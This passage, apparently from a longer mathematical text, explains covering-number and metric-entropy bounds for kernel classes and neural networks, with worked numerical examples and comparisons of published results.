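The eigenvalues of the kernel give more precise results, at least in the L2 distance. The kernel defines an operator that turns a function g into the function whose value at x is the average of K(x, t)g(t) over inputs t. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be its eigenfunctions, orthonormal in L2(P), and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … the eigenvalues. Then K(x, t) is the sum of λⱼφⱼ(x)φⱼ(t), and the ball of radius R consists of the functions a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … with

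a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + … ≤ R²

In the L2 distance this is an ellipsoid with semi-axes R√λⱼ. Axes much shorter than ε hardly affect the covering number. If the semi-axes are c/j^b, about D = (c/ε)^(1/b) of them are longer than ε, and comparing volumes in those D dimensions gives

ln N(H, ε) ≥ sum of ln(c/(j^b ε)) for j up to D ≈ bD = b(c/ε)^(1/b)

Allard and Bölcskei (2025), in *Metric Entropy of Ellipsoids in Banach Spaces*, prove that this is the leading term of the entropy, including the constant, for every b > 0. Earlier work had established it for b ≥ 1/2. They also derive the next term when the semi-axes are known more precisely.

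For example, the kernel min(x, t) on [0, 1] generates the functions with f(0) = 0 whose squared slope has a finite integral. With uniform inputs, the eigenvalues are 1/((j − ½)²π²), so the semi-axes are about R/(πj) and the entropy is about R/(πε). The entropy is about 32 when R = 1 and ε = 0.01. The L2 distance never exceeds the supremum distance, so the volume argument also gives a lower bound on the entropy in the supremum norm.

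Williamson, Smola and Schölkopf brought a version of this approach to learning theory. They describe the hypothesis space as the image of a unit ball under a linear operator and bound the operator's entropy numbers. The k-th entropy number is the smallest radius at which 2^k − 1 balls cover the image, so entropy numbers and covering numbers contain the same information. Takhanov's *Spectral bounds of the ε-entropy of kernel classes* (2022) also uses the ellipsoid to derive upper and lower bounds from the eigenvalues. These bounds are tight for the Gaussian kernel.

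An upper bound in the supremum norm needs one more fact. If we drop all terms beyond the D-th, the value of f at x changes by at most

R √( λ_(D+1) φ_(D+1)(x)² + λ_(D+2) φ_(D+2)(x)² + … )

If a single constant bounds the absolute value of every eigenfunction, this error can be bounded using the eigenvalues alone. Williamson and colleagues relied on a claim that every continuous positive definite kernel has such a constant.

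### Zhou's counterexample

The claim is false. Zhou (2002) gave a counterexample in *The Covering Number in Learning Theory*, following an observation by Steve Smale. It starts from a smooth bump that is zero outside [1/4, 7/4]. The j-th function in a sequence is this bump compressed by a factor of 8^j and rescaled to have L2 norm 1. The compressed bumps don't overlap, so they are orthogonal. Zhou completes them to an orthonormal basis with other smooth functions and gives each basis function a positive eigenvalue, small enough that the resulting kernel has derivatives of every order. The bumps are eigenfunctions of this kernel, but their heights grow like 8^(j/2), so the tenth is 32,768 times as high as the normalised original bump. A smooth kernel with rapidly falling eigenvalues can therefore have eigenfunctions that are not uniformly bounded.

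This invalidates the estimates of Williamson and colleagues as general results. They still hold for kernels whose eigenfunctions are known to be bounded, such as periodic kernels, which have sines and cosines as eigenfunctions. Estimates for a periodic version of the Gaussian kernel don't carry over to the Gaussian kernel itself. Every function in the periodic kernel's space takes the same value at both ends of the interval, but the Gaussian kernel's space contains the functions exp(−(x − c)²), which do so only when c is the midpoint. In 2002 Zhou expected the Gaussian eigenfunctions on [−1, 1] to be bounded but knew of no proof. The L2 entropy of the ellipsoid is unaffected, since it depends only on the eigenvalues.

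Zhou avoids eigenfunctions by using the values of f on a grid y₁, …, y_m. For any weights w₁, …, w_m, the reproducing property gives

f(x) − Σ wᵢ f(yᵢ) = ⟨f, K(x, ·) − Σ wᵢ K(yᵢ, ·)⟩

The right side is at most R times the norm of K(x, ·) − Σ wᵢ K(yᵢ, ·). If, for every x, some weights make this norm at most η/(2R), then the values of f at the m grid points determine f to within η/2. We then only need to cover a ball in m dimensions, so the entropy is at most m times a logarithm.

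For a kernel on [0, 1] with s derivatives, the norm falls like m^(−s/2), which gives an entropy of order (R/η)^(2/s) up to a logarithm. Zhou prints the exponent as 1/s because the proof bounds the squared norm and then omits the square root. The exponent 1/s cannot be right in general, since the ball in one of Zhou's examples is essentially a Sobolev ball with three derivatives, and its entropy has exponent 1/3, while the printed bound has 1/4. The results for the Gaussian kernel don't contain this error.

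### The Gaussian kernel

With N grid points per coordinate, the error for the Gaussian kernel falls exponentially in N, so N only has to grow like ln(R/η). The grid has about N^d points, and Zhou obtains an entropy of order (ln(R/η))^(d+1). Zhou conjectured that the true exponent is d/2 + 1. In 2011 Thomas Kühn disproved this by showing that the exact order for the unit ball is

(ln(1/ε))^(d+1) / (ln ln(1/ε))^d

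We can see the reason for this form with one input and K(x, t) = exp(−(x − t)²). Expanding the factor exp(2xt) as a power series shows that the functions

eⱼ(x) = √(2^j/j!) · x^j exp(−x²), for j = 0, 1, 2, …

form an orthonormal basis of the kernel space. On [−1, 1], keeping only the first 11 of them changes a function in the unit ball by at most 0.0029. To reach a total accuracy of 0.01, we cover the remaining 11-dimensional set to within 0.0071, which takes at most (1 + 2/0.0071)¹¹ balls. The entropy is therefore at most 62. In general, because of the factorial, the number of basis functions needed is only of order ln(1/ε)/ln ln(1/ε), and each coefficient adds order ln(1/ε) to the entropy. In d dimensions the basis consists of products, so the number of basis functions rises to the d-th power.

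*A Closer Look at Covering Number Bounds for Gaussian Kernels* (Steinwart and Fischer, 2019) proves upper bounds of the same order as Kühn's, with explicit constants. The table gives entropies for balls of radius 1 with one input. The first row is a lower bound and the others are upper bounds in the supremum norm.

| Space | ε = 0.01 | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel min(x, t) on [0, 1] | 31 | 3,180 | 318,000 |
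| Gaussian on [−1, 1], basis argument above | 62 | 162 | 296 |
| Gaussian on [−1, 1], Steinwart and Fischer | 88 | 208 | 371 |
| Gaussian on [0, 1], Zhou | 10,100 | 14,800 | 20,400 |

At ε = 0.01 these bounds don't show that the Gaussian ball is smaller, but by ε = 10⁻⁶ its entropy is lower by a factor of at least 1,000. In higher dimensions the difference is already large at ε = 0.01. On the unit ball in ten dimensions, Steinwart and Fischer's upper bound on the Gaussian ball's entropy is about 16 million, while the entropy of the 1-Lipschitz functions is at least 10¹². But 16 million is still far too large for most sample sizes, so a power of a logarithm is small only when d is small.

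Steinwart and Fischer also give a bound of the form (constant) · ε^(−p) for every p > 0, like Cucker and Smale's bound for smooth kernels but with a known constant. As p shrinks, their estimate of the constant grows like (1/p)^(d+1)/(ln(1/p))^d. Setting p = 1/ln(1/ε) makes the factor ε^(−p) equal to e, and the bound then has the same order as Kühn's.

Avetisyan, Gonzalez and Ruzhansky (2026), in *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces and entropy Kolmogorov numbers on compact Lie Groups*, extend these estimates to compact Lie groups, such as the circle or the set of rotations of three-dimensional space. According to their survey of earlier results, the entropy on spheres is of order (ln(1/ε))^(d+1) when the kernel's coefficients fall geometrically. On a compact Lie group of dimension d, if the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as the frequency to the power −β, with β > d, the entropy is at most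 of order (1/ε)^(2d/(β−d)), times a logarithm. If the eigenvalues fall no faster than exp(−2ω · frequency^γ) for some constant ω, the entropy is at least of order (ln(1/ε))^(1+d/γ).

The upper bound is not always sharp. On the circle, a kernel with β = 4 generates a Sobolev space with two derivatives. The entropy of this space has exponent 1/2, but the bound gives 2/3.

### From entropy to a learning rate

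For the Sobolev ball, Theorem C* requires

n ≥ (288M²/ε) · [ (24CRM/ε)^(d/s) + ln(1/δ) ]

up to a slight increase in C. Solving for ε gives an excess risk of order n^(−s/(s+d)). The best possible rate is n^(−2s/(2s+d)). With ten inputs, six derivatives and 10,000 examples, these rates are 0.032 and 0.007, ignoring constants.

The eigenvalues lead directly to the better rate. As van der Laan explains, faster decay leaves fewer active directions at a given scale. For the Sobolev ball the eigenvalues fall like j^(−2s/d), so about r^(−d/(2s)) of them exceed r. In the local analysis, the functions with mean square at most r then behave like a space of that dimension, and the excess risk is of the order of the dimension divided by n. Setting

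r = r^(−d/(2s)) / n

gives r = n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Chaining near the best function gives the same rate, since the entropy exponent is p = d/s, and the lower bounds of Rakhlin and colleagues show that no method can improve on it in general.

For the Gaussian kernel, a single cover already gives the right order, because the entropy is nearly the same at radius ε as at radius √ε. Both arguments therefore give 1/n times the same power of logarithms. For example, take one input in [−1, 1], R = 1 and labels between 0 and 1, so that M = 2. With Steinwart and Fischer's bound and a failure probability of 5%, Theorem C* requires about 1.5 million examples for ε = 0.1 and about 22 million for ε = 0.01. The number of examples grows by a factor of 15 when ε falls tenfold, whereas a rate of 1/√n would imply a factor of at least 100.

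These rates concern only the excess risk within the ball. The approximation error can fall much more slowly. Steinwart and Fischer recall that with a Gaussian kernel of fixed width, this error does not fall at any polynomial rate as we relax the penalty on the norm, unless the regression function is infinitely differentiable. In practice we therefore choose the width from the data, usually making the kernel narrower as the sample grows, so the hypothesis space is a union of balls.

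### A union over kernel widths

Let K_σ(x, t) = exp(−σ²(x − t)²), where a larger σ means a narrower kernel, and let H be the union of the unit balls for all σ between 1 and 10. This union is not convex, because it contains exp(−x²) and exp(−100x²), which have norm 1 for σ = 1 and σ = 10 respectively, but not their average. The narrower function, exp(−100x²), belongs only to spaces with σ above 10/√2, or about 7.1, so the average is not in any space with a smaller σ. In the spaces with larger σ, exp(−x²) has a squared norm of at least 5 and the average has a squared norm above 1.2, so the average lies outside their unit balls.

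A cover of the union needs only a grid of values of σ. Every function in the unit ball for σ has the form f(x) = h(σx), with h in the unit ball for σ = 1, and h satisfies |h(u) − h(v)| ≤ √2 |u − v|. On [−1, 1], replacing σ by σ′ therefore changes f by at most √2 |σ − σ′|. If the grid has spacing ε/√2, the nearest grid value changes f by at most ε/2. For ε = 0.01 the grid has 1,273 values. We cover the unit ball at each of them to within ε/2, so

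entropy of the union at ε ≤ (largest entropy of a single ball at ε/2) + ln 1,273

and ln 1,273 is only 7.1.

The individual balls contribute much more. We can bound the largest entropy by cutting [−1, 1] into ten intervals of length 0.2. Stretching each interval to length 2 turns a function from the ball with σ = 10, restricted to that interval, into a function from the ball with σ = 1. Covering the intervals separately therefore gives a bound of ten times the entropy for σ = 1, or about 1,030 at radius 0.005. Steinwart and Fischer use this argument in d dimensions to obtain an entropy bound that grows like σ^d, whereas their direct calculation gave σ^(2d). They also allow a different σ for each coordinate, in which case the grid of widths adds 7.1d to the entropy.

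If σ has no upper limit, the supremum-norm cover is infinite, because the functions exp(−σ²x²) become arbitrarily steep. Ying and Zhou, in *Learnability of Gaussians with Flexible Variances*, show that uniform convergence still holds for the union over all widths, with a sample size that works for every distribution. Their proof uses Rademacher averages and empirical covers.

The union isn't convex, so Theorem C* does not apply to it. But each ball in the union is convex, so we can run ERM separately for each width on the grid and combine the results with the star estimator on fresh data. Choosing among 1,273 functions adds about 7.1/n to the excess risk, up to a constant. Making the grid a hundred times finer reduces the error from rounding σ and raises the 7.1 only to 11.8.

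### Few terms and penalties below exponent 1

Some kernel methods limit the number of terms instead of the norm. Consider the functions

c₁K(x₁, x) + … + c_kK(x_k, x) with |c₁| + … + |c_k| ≤ 1

for the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, where we may choose the centres x₁, …, x_k freely. The average of two such functions can have 2k terms, so the space is not convex. But each K(xᵢ, ·) has norm 1, so all these functions lie in the unit ball, and any cover of the ball also covers them.

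In high dimensions a grid of parameters gives a much smaller cover. Let k = 5 and ε = 0.01, with inputs and centres in the unit ball in ten dimensions. Changing a centre by a distance t changes K(xᵢ, ·) by at most 0.86t. It is enough to allow 1,000 values for each coefficient and 543 for each coordinate of each centre, so the entropy is at most

5 · (ln 1,000 + 10 ln 543) ≈ 350

compared with the bound of 16 million for the full ball. With a single input, the same calculation gives 60, almost the same as the 62 for the full ball.

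Penalties on the coefficients with an exponent q below 1 also favour functions with few large terms. The constraint is then |c₁|^q + |c₂|^q + … ≤ 1, with any number of terms, and the resulting space is not convex either. For q = 1/2, K(x₁, ·) and K(x₂, ·) both satisfy the constraint, but their average has coefficients 1/2 and 1/2, whose square roots add up to about 1.41.

The constraint makes the coefficients fall quickly. If we sort them by size, the i-th is at most i^(−1/q), which is 1/i² for q = 1/2. The terms after the k-th add up to less than 1/k, so 200 terms approximate every function in the space to within 0.005. Covering the 200-term expansions to within another 0.005, by the same grid method, gives an entropy of about 16,000 in ten dimensions. The number of terms needed grows without limit as q approaches 1. When q is close to 1 and distances are measured on the sample, we can get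 a smaller cover by selecting terms at random, a method Bartlett attributes to Maurey. This method needs only 1/ε² terms even at q = 1, where the space is convex.

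## What do covers built from a network's parameters show?

For short kernel expansions in high dimensions, a grid of parameters gave a far smaller cover than the smoothness of the kernel did. To cover neural networks the same way, we round every weight to a multiple of a small step, bound how much the rounding can change the output, and count the rounded networks.

### Rounding every weight

Consider ReLU networks with inputs in [0, 1]^d and L layers, where L no longer stands for the expected loss. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a bias, and every layer except the last then replaces negative values by zero. No layer has more than W inputs or outputs, and all weights and biases lie between −B and B, with B ≥ 1. If two networks have the same architecture and their weights differ by at most η, then their outputs differ at every input by at most

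L (W + 1)^L B^(L−1) η

*Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024) builds its cover on this lemma. To prove it, we change the weights one layer at a time. Each layer before layer j increases the bound on the values by a factor of at most (W + 1)B, so the values entering layer j are at most ((W + 1)B)^(j−1). Changing the weights of layer j by η therefore changes its output by at most (W + 1)η times this bound, and each of the L − j later layers multiplies the change by at most WB. Each layer thus contributes at most (W + 1)^L B^(L−1) η, so the total change over all L layers is at most L(W + 1)^L B^(L−1) η.

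Now round every weight towards zero to a multiple of 2^(−b), which changes it by less than 2^(−b) and keeps it within the limits. The rounded networks form a cover of radius ε if

b = log₂( L(W + 1)^L B^(L−1) / ε ), rounded up

A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output, with weights in [−1, 1], has 10,100 + 10,100 + 101 = 20,301 parameters. The lemma's factor is 3 · 101³, or about 3.1 million, so a radius of 0.1 requires b = 25. Each parameter then has 2²⁶ + 1 possible values, or about 26 bits, and the entropy is at most about 530,000 bits. Almost 22 of the 26 bits per parameter come from the factor of 3.1 million, which is large because later layers can amplify a rounding error. The radius of 0.1 accounts for only about 3 bits.

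Treating networks as identical when they differ only in the order of their hidden neurons would save at most log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits per hidden layer, which is negligible here. Petersen and Zech derive a similar cover for other activation functions that are Lipschitz and equal zero at zero. For this architecture and an activation with Lipschitz constant 1, their bound is about 670,000 bits.

### From bits to examples

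With all weights equal to 1, the example network can output values above a million, so we truncate its output to [0, 1] to keep the squared loss bounded. Truncation never increases the distance between two functions, so the cover remains valid.

A cover of radius 0.1 is too coarse to guarantee an excess risk of 0.1, because the squared losses of a function and the centre that covers it can differ by 0.2. Halving the radius adds one bit per parameter to the entropy. Theorem C uses a radius of 0.00625, at which the entropy is about 609,000 bits. For labels in [0, 1] and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem requires about 349 million examples. Sutherland's tighter argument uses a radius of 0.001 and requires about 25 million, or more than 1,200 examples per parameter.

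The table applies Sutherland's argument to restricted versions of the same network. If we store each weight in 16 bits, there are at most 2^324,816 networks, so the union bound applies without a cover. If only 1,000 parameters are nonzero, specifying their positions adds about 5,700 bits.

| Parameters of the example network | Entropy bound in bits | Examples for excess risk 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers in [−1, 1] | 670,000 | 25 million |
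| 16-bit numbers | 325,000 | 11 million |
| 4-bit numbers | 81,000 | 2.9 million |
| Real numbers in [−1, 1], at most 1,000 nonzero | 39,000 | 1.5 million |

Ou and Bölcskei prove that, for sufficiently wide and deep networks with weights stored to a fixed precision, the entropy is of the order of the number of bits needed to store the weights or the number needed for the rounding cover, whichever is smaller. At coarse radii the entropy behaves as it does for networks with real weights, but at fine radii it stops growing as the radius shrinks.

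### Could a cleverer cover be much smaller?

The rounding argument gives only an upper bound. For all ReLU networks of width at most W, depth at most L and weights at most B, Ou and Bölcskei also prove a lower bound of the same order. When W and L are at least 60 and ε < 1/2, the entropy lies between two constant multiples of

W²L · log₂( (W + 1)^L B^L / ε )

The factor W²L is on the order of the number of weights, and the logarithm is on the order of the number of bits per weight. The result holds in the supremum norm and every Lₚ distance on the cube.

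One-input networks are enough for the lower bound, since a network can ignore its other inputs. The proof uses continuous functions on [0, 1] that are zero at 0 and linear on each of N equal intervals. At each later breakpoint, a function takes one of m + 1 equally spaced heights from 0 to E. If two such functions first differ at some breakpoint, the interval just before it contributes at least E/(2mN) to their average distance. With m about E/(4εN), any two of these functions are more than ε apart, so the logarithm of the packing number is at least about N log₂(E/(4εN)).

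Networks can produce these functions with N of order W²L. About half of the layers can produce them at a small height, and each remaining layer can multiply the height by a constant times BW. The final height E therefore grows exponentially with depth, and log₂(E/ε) is of order L log₂(BW) + log₂(1/ε).

The two bounds grow in the same way, but their constants differ greatly. For W = L = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 7 bits and the upper bound is about 20 billion. A direct count for the full-width network gives 677 million, and a less simplified form of the lower bound gives about 2,400. Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants to keep the proof simple and say they can be improved.

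The lower bound also relies on functions with exponentially large values, which truncation would remove. For truncated outputs, an approximation result gives a lower bound instead. Networks with one input and weights at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on [0, 1] with values in [−1, 1] to within a constant times 1/(W²L² log W). The entropy of these Lipschitz functions at radius ε is of order 1/ε, so at that radius the networks must have entropy of at least order W²L² log W, even after truncation to [−1, 1]. The logarithm of the rounding cover's size has the same order at that radius.

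Lower bounds of this kind limit how much networks can be compressed. If every network in a large class lies within ε of some network in a smaller class, then covering the smaller class at radius ε takes at least as many balls as covering the larger class at radius 4ε. A class with far fewer weights can meet this requirement only if its weights are allowed to be exponentially larger. The same comparison shows that plain rounding uses, up to a constant factor, the fewest bits per weight needed to approximate every network in the class. These are worst-case results, so trained networks may be much easier to compress.

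### Comparison with the VC dimension

Peter Bartlett, Nick Harvey, Christopher Liaw and Abbas Mehrabian published nearly tight bounds on the VC dimension of ReLU networks in 2019. Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, quote the corresponding upper bound on the pseudo-dimension, of order W²L² log(WL), which holds without a limit on the weights. Rounding the parameters gives an entropy of nearly the same order, W²L² log W, at a fixed radius and with B = 1.

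A limit on the weights doesn't reduce the VC dimension of classifiers that use the sign of the output. Multiplying all weight matrices by some t between 0 and 1, and the biases in layer j by t^j, multiplies the output by t^L, so its sign stays the same. For small enough t, all the weights lie within any given limit. As with kernel balls, the limit restricts the size of the margins but not the patterns of signs.

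The limit does change how the entropy depends on the radius. Without it, the covering number in the supremum norm is infinite, even if we truncate the output to [−1, 1]. But truncation does help in the L2 distance of any distribution P. The truncation itself is a small ReLU network,

−1 + max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1)

so the truncated networks have a pseudo-dimension of the same order as before. The pseudo-dimension bounds the fat-shattering dimension, which in turn bounds the covering number, as in the earlier result for real-valued classes. Ou and Bölcskei obtain an entropy of at most a constant times

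W²L² log(WL) · log(1/ε)

The result holds for every P, including the uniform distribution on the sample points, so it also provides empirical covers.

Here log(1/ε) multiplies the whole expression, whereas with bounded weights it multiplies only W²L. For W = L = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.001, this expression is about 13 billion and the one for bounded weights is about 0.7 billion, ignoring constants.

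Covering numbers can also be bounded without limiting the weights or using shattering. On a fixed sample, the outputs of a network with a polynomial activation are polynomials in its weights. Zhang and Kileel (2023), in *Covering Number of Real Algebraic Varieties and Beyond*, bound the covering number of any bounded set that is the image of a polynomial map. For a map of degree d with p parameters and n output coordinates, the entropy at scale ε is at most of order p(log(1/ε) + log n + log d). With the activation x², the degree roughly doubles with each layer, so log d is roughly proportional to the depth. They extend the method to rational activations, and then to ReLU networks by approximating them with rational ones.

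### Why non-convexity does no harm in regression

ERM over a non-convex set of networks can converge as slowly as 1/√n, but many theorems give a faster rate because they measure the distance from f̂ to the regression function g instead of to the best network in H.

Suppose yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where the noise ξᵢ is Gaussian with variance σ². Let f be any network in H, and write Eₙ for the average over the sample. Since f̂ minimises the empirical risk,

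Eₙ(f̂ − g)² ≤ Eₙ(f − g)² + (2/n) Σ ξᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))

We replace f̂ in the last term with the nearest of N centres. For a fixed centre h, the average of ξᵢ(h(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)) has a standard deviation of σ/√n times the distance from h to f on the sample. It is therefore rare for any of the N centres to have an average above t times its distance from f, where t is about σ√(2 ln N / n).

Let a be the distance on the sample from f̂ to g, and A the distance from f to g. The distance from f̂ to f is at most a + A, so if we ignore the rounding to the nearest centre,

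a² ≤ A² + 2t(a + A)

Now 2ta ≤ a²/2 + 2t² and 2tA ≤ A² + t². Substituting both gives

a² ≤ 4A² + 6t²

and t² is proportional to the entropy divided by n, not to its square root.

The bound also extends easily to new inputs. If g and the networks have values between −R and R, the squared difference (f − g)² lies between 0 and 4R², so its variance is at most 4R² times its mean. This is a Bernstein condition, and it holds whatever the shape of H.

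Ou and Bölcskei state the result as follows. Suppose some network in H lies within ε of g in the L2(P) distance, and training comes within ε² of the smallest empirical risk. Then the expected squared distance from f̂ to g is at most

C (1 + σ² + R²) · ( ε² + [log₂ N(H, ε²) + 1] / n )

with the supremum norm in the covering number and C = 1,200. Ma and Yang use chaining near the best function instead, which requires the class to be star-shaped around zero. Networks with bounded weights have this property, as noted earlier. Truncated networks may not, but adding the missing segments costs only a logarithm in the entropy. The proof also involves differences between two networks. A network of twice the width can compute these, so the cover needs only a constant factor more bits.

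The bound does not require convexity, but it multiplies the approximation error by 4. Because of this factor, it does not rule out the slow rate for a fixed misspecified class, and neither does the similar bound of Deng and colleagues. In the example with two equally good ReLU neurons, the best squared distance to g was 2/3, but the bound never falls below 8/3. If the network grows with the sample so that A² and the entropy term shrink at the same rate, the factor of 4 affects only the constant.

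The constants matter a great deal for samples of realistic size. For the example network with R = 1, σ = 0.1 and radius 0.001, the sharpest form of the theorem in Ou and Bölcskei's proof requires about 6 billion examples to bring the entropy term below 0.1.

### How large should the network be?

Suppose g has bounded derivatives up to order s on the d-dimensional cube. A ReLU network with P nonzero weights and a depth that grows logarithmically can approximate g to within about P^(−s/d), and its entropy is about P, in both cases up to logarithmic factors. The squared approximation error and the entropy term are then

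P^(−2s/d) and P/n

They balance when P is about n^(d/(2s+d)), which gives the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)). This is the optimal rate that kernel methods also reach.

Petersen and Zech balance the same two errors for a general Lipschitz loss. The terms become P^(−s/d) and √(P/n), so the best P is the same, but the rate is the square root of the squared-loss rate. In the earlier example with ten inputs, six derivatives and 10,000 examples, this raises the rate from 0.007 to 0.081, ignoring constants and logarithms. Balancing the terms gives a network with about 66 weights, far fewer than the number of examples. Petersen and Zech stress, however, that upper bounds of this kind do not show that larger networks fail.

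Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved near-optimal rates for ReLU networks in 2020, including for functions composed of simpler smooth functions. His hypothesis space limits the number of nonzero weights, and ERM under this limit is hard to compute. Later work removed the limit, but the rates still included large logarithmic factors.

Ou and Bölcskei remove these factors for 1-Lipschitz functions on [0, 1], where the best possible rate is n^(−2/3). The best earlier bound had an extra factor of (log n)⁶. With natural logarithms and no other constants, such a bound falls below 1 only at about 25 trillion examples. The earlier approximation used arbitrarily large weights, so the proof had to rely on the VC dimension. Ou and Bölcskei use networks of fixed width with weights at most 1 and a depth L proportional to n^(1/6). The approximation error is of order 1/L², so its square is of order n^(−2/3).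 The entropy is of order

L · (L + log n)

which is of order n^(1/3), because log n grows more slowly than L. Dividing by n again gives n^(−2/3).

The number of weights in these networks grows only like n^(1/6), but the number of bits per weight is proportional to L. The constants are again large, and for 10,000 examples with a single input, the construction requires more than 560 layers of at least 61 neurons, or over two million weights.

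### Smooth activations and functions made of waves

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* that depth need not grow if the activation is smooth, as with GELU and SiLU, two common alternatives to ReLU. Networks with six or seven layers reach the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for every smoothness s, up to logarithmic factors, without limiting the number of nonzero weights. With ReLU, the depth limits how much smoothness a network can use.

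The weights in this construction must grow as the accuracy improves. With d = 10, s = 6 and six layers, the limit on their size grows like ε^(−18.3), which is about 10¹⁸ at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. In Petersen and Zech's cover, such a limit adds about 300 bits per weight. This grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, so it doesn't affect the rate, but it would dominate a numerical bound.

In high dimensions, even the best rate for smooth functions is slow unless s is large. Ma and Yang therefore consider spectral Barron functions, which are combinations of waves. If F(ξ) is the Fourier transform of g, the integral of (1 + |ξ|)^s |F(ξ)| over all frequencies must be at most 1. Such a function is close to a sum of N waves, with an error of about N^(−1/2−s/d), and a small ReLU network can approximate each wave. With P nonzero weights, the balance is now between

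P^(−1−2s/d) and P/n

which gives the rate n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s)). Ma and Yang prove that this rate is optimal up to logarithms. It is faster than 1/√n in every dimension.

For d = 10, s = 1 and 10,000 examples, the rate is 0.007, compared with 0.215 for functions with one bounded derivative. The improvement comes from the assumption on g, since the networks and their covers are of the same kind as before. The upper bound also includes the factor (log n)^((7d+12s)/(2d+2s)), which is about (log n)^3.7 here. If the logarithms are natural and there are no other factors, the bound falls below 1 only at about a billion examples.

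## What do covers built from weight norms and ranks show, up to transformers?

When we round every weight, the entropy of the cover is at least proportional to the number of weights. Maurey's sampling argument, which Bartlett used for networks with one hidden layer, avoids this dependence by replacing a weighted average of many pieces with the plain average of a few chosen at random. The size of the cover then depends mainly on the total weight of the pieces.

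### Covering a layer by sampling its entries

Take again the linear predictors w·x with |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1 and input coordinates between −1 and 1, which form the convex hull of 2d functions. For every predictor, some average of k of these functions lies within 1/√k of it in the L2 distance on the sample. There are at most (2d)^k such averages, so

ln N(H, ε) ≤ k ln(2d), with k equal to 1/ε² rounded up

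For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the sampling bound is about 760, while the volume argument gives 1,000 ln 40, or about 3,700. For a million coordinates and the same ε, the bounds are 1,450 and 3.7 million. But sampling gives the larger bound when ε is small enough, since 1/ε² grows much faster than ln(1/ε). With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, sampling gives 76,000 and the volume argument 6,000.

The argument extends to a whole layer, a matrix A that turns d inputs into m outputs. Let the inputs have length at most b. For each output, take the Euclidean length of the weights that enter it, and let a be the sum of these lengths. This sum is the (2,1)-norm of A. Each piece now sends one input coordinate, scaled to have root mean square 1 on the sample, to one output. If rᵢ is the root mean square of coordinate i, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total weight of the pieces:

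Σⱼ Σᵢ |Aⱼᵢ| rᵢ ≤ a · √(r₁² + … + r_d²) ≤ ab

Averaging k sampled pieces therefore gives an error of at most ab/√k. Counting signs, there are 2dm pieces, so the entropy of the layer at radius ε is at most about (ab/ε)² ln(2dm). Each centre is a matrix with at most k nonzero entries, whatever the size of A.

### From one layer to a deep network

Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky turned this into a bound for deep networks in 2017. Suppose layer j has (2,1)-norm at most aⱼ and spectral norm at most sⱼ, which is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The activation is ReLU, and there are no biases. Write P for the product s₁s₂…s_L. The vectors that enter layer j have length at most b·s₁…sⱼ₋₁, and the later layers can multiply an error by at most sⱼ₊₁…s_L. If layer j may contribute δⱼ to the error of the final output, covering it takes an entropy of order

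(bP)² · (aⱼ/sⱼ)² / δⱼ² · ln(2W²)

where W is again the width. The contributions δⱼ must add up to ε. The total entropy is smallest when δⱼ is proportional to (aⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3), which gives

ln N(H, ε) of order (bP/ε)² · [ (a₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (a_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]³ · ln(2W²)

The width appears only in the logarithm. Entropy of order 1/ε² is the borderline case for Dudley's integral, which adds a factor of ln n. With the ramp loss at margin γ, the result is

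classification error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + order bR/(γ√n)

up to logarithms and a confidence term, where R is P times the square bracket to the power 3/2. A union bound over a list of possible norms, as for the weight limits 1, 2, 4, 8, …, allows us to use the norms of the trained network.

Doubling the weights of one layer doubles R, but it also doubles the network's output and every margin, so only the ratio R/γ matters. If all L layers have the same norms, R is s^L · L^(3/2) · a/s. With ten layers and a/s = 10, R is about 316 if s = 1 and about 324,000 if s = 2. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky also allow the (2,1)-norm to measure each weight matrix's distance from a matrix fixed in advance, such as the initial weights, so a layer that training hardly changes contributes little.

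Noah Golowich, Alexander Rakhlin and Ohad Shamir bounded the Rademacher complexity directly in 2018, without a cover. The earlier direct argument lost a factor of 2 at each layer. They instead bound the average of exp(λ · largest signed sum) and take the logarithm at the end. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but inside the logarithm, so L layers add L ln 2 instead of multiplying the bound by 2^L. With Fⱼ the Frobenius norm of layer j, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the best choice of λ,

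Rad(H) ≤ b · (1 + √(2L ln 2)) · F₁F₂…F_L / √n

The width does not appear, and for ten layers the bracket is 4.7. Which bound is smaller depends on the matrices. If every layer is a 100 × 100 rotation, the spectral norms are 1, the Frobenius norms are 10 and the (2,1)-norms are 100. The product of the Frobenius norms is then 10¹⁰, while R is about 3,200. If every layer has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, all three norms are 1. The factor in the direct bound is then 4.7, while R is 32.

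Both bounds contain a product over layers, which can grow exponentially with depth. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, separate this repeated rescaling across layers from the effect of composing nonlinear functions. In their classes, each function is a linear combination of activated functions from the layer before, with coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The layers can have any width. In many cases, their upper bounds on the metric entropy grow only mildly with depth.

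For ReLU networks with one input, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that depth enlarges the class by at most a fixed factor, so the entropy bound for one hidden layer holds at every depth. The total change in slope of such a function along the line is bounded, so a sawtooth with 1,000 teeth must have slopes of order 1/1,000 or less. Deep networks are known to produce steep, rapidly oscillating functions with few neurons, but only with weights whose effects multiply from layer to layer.

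### Splitting a matrix by its singular values

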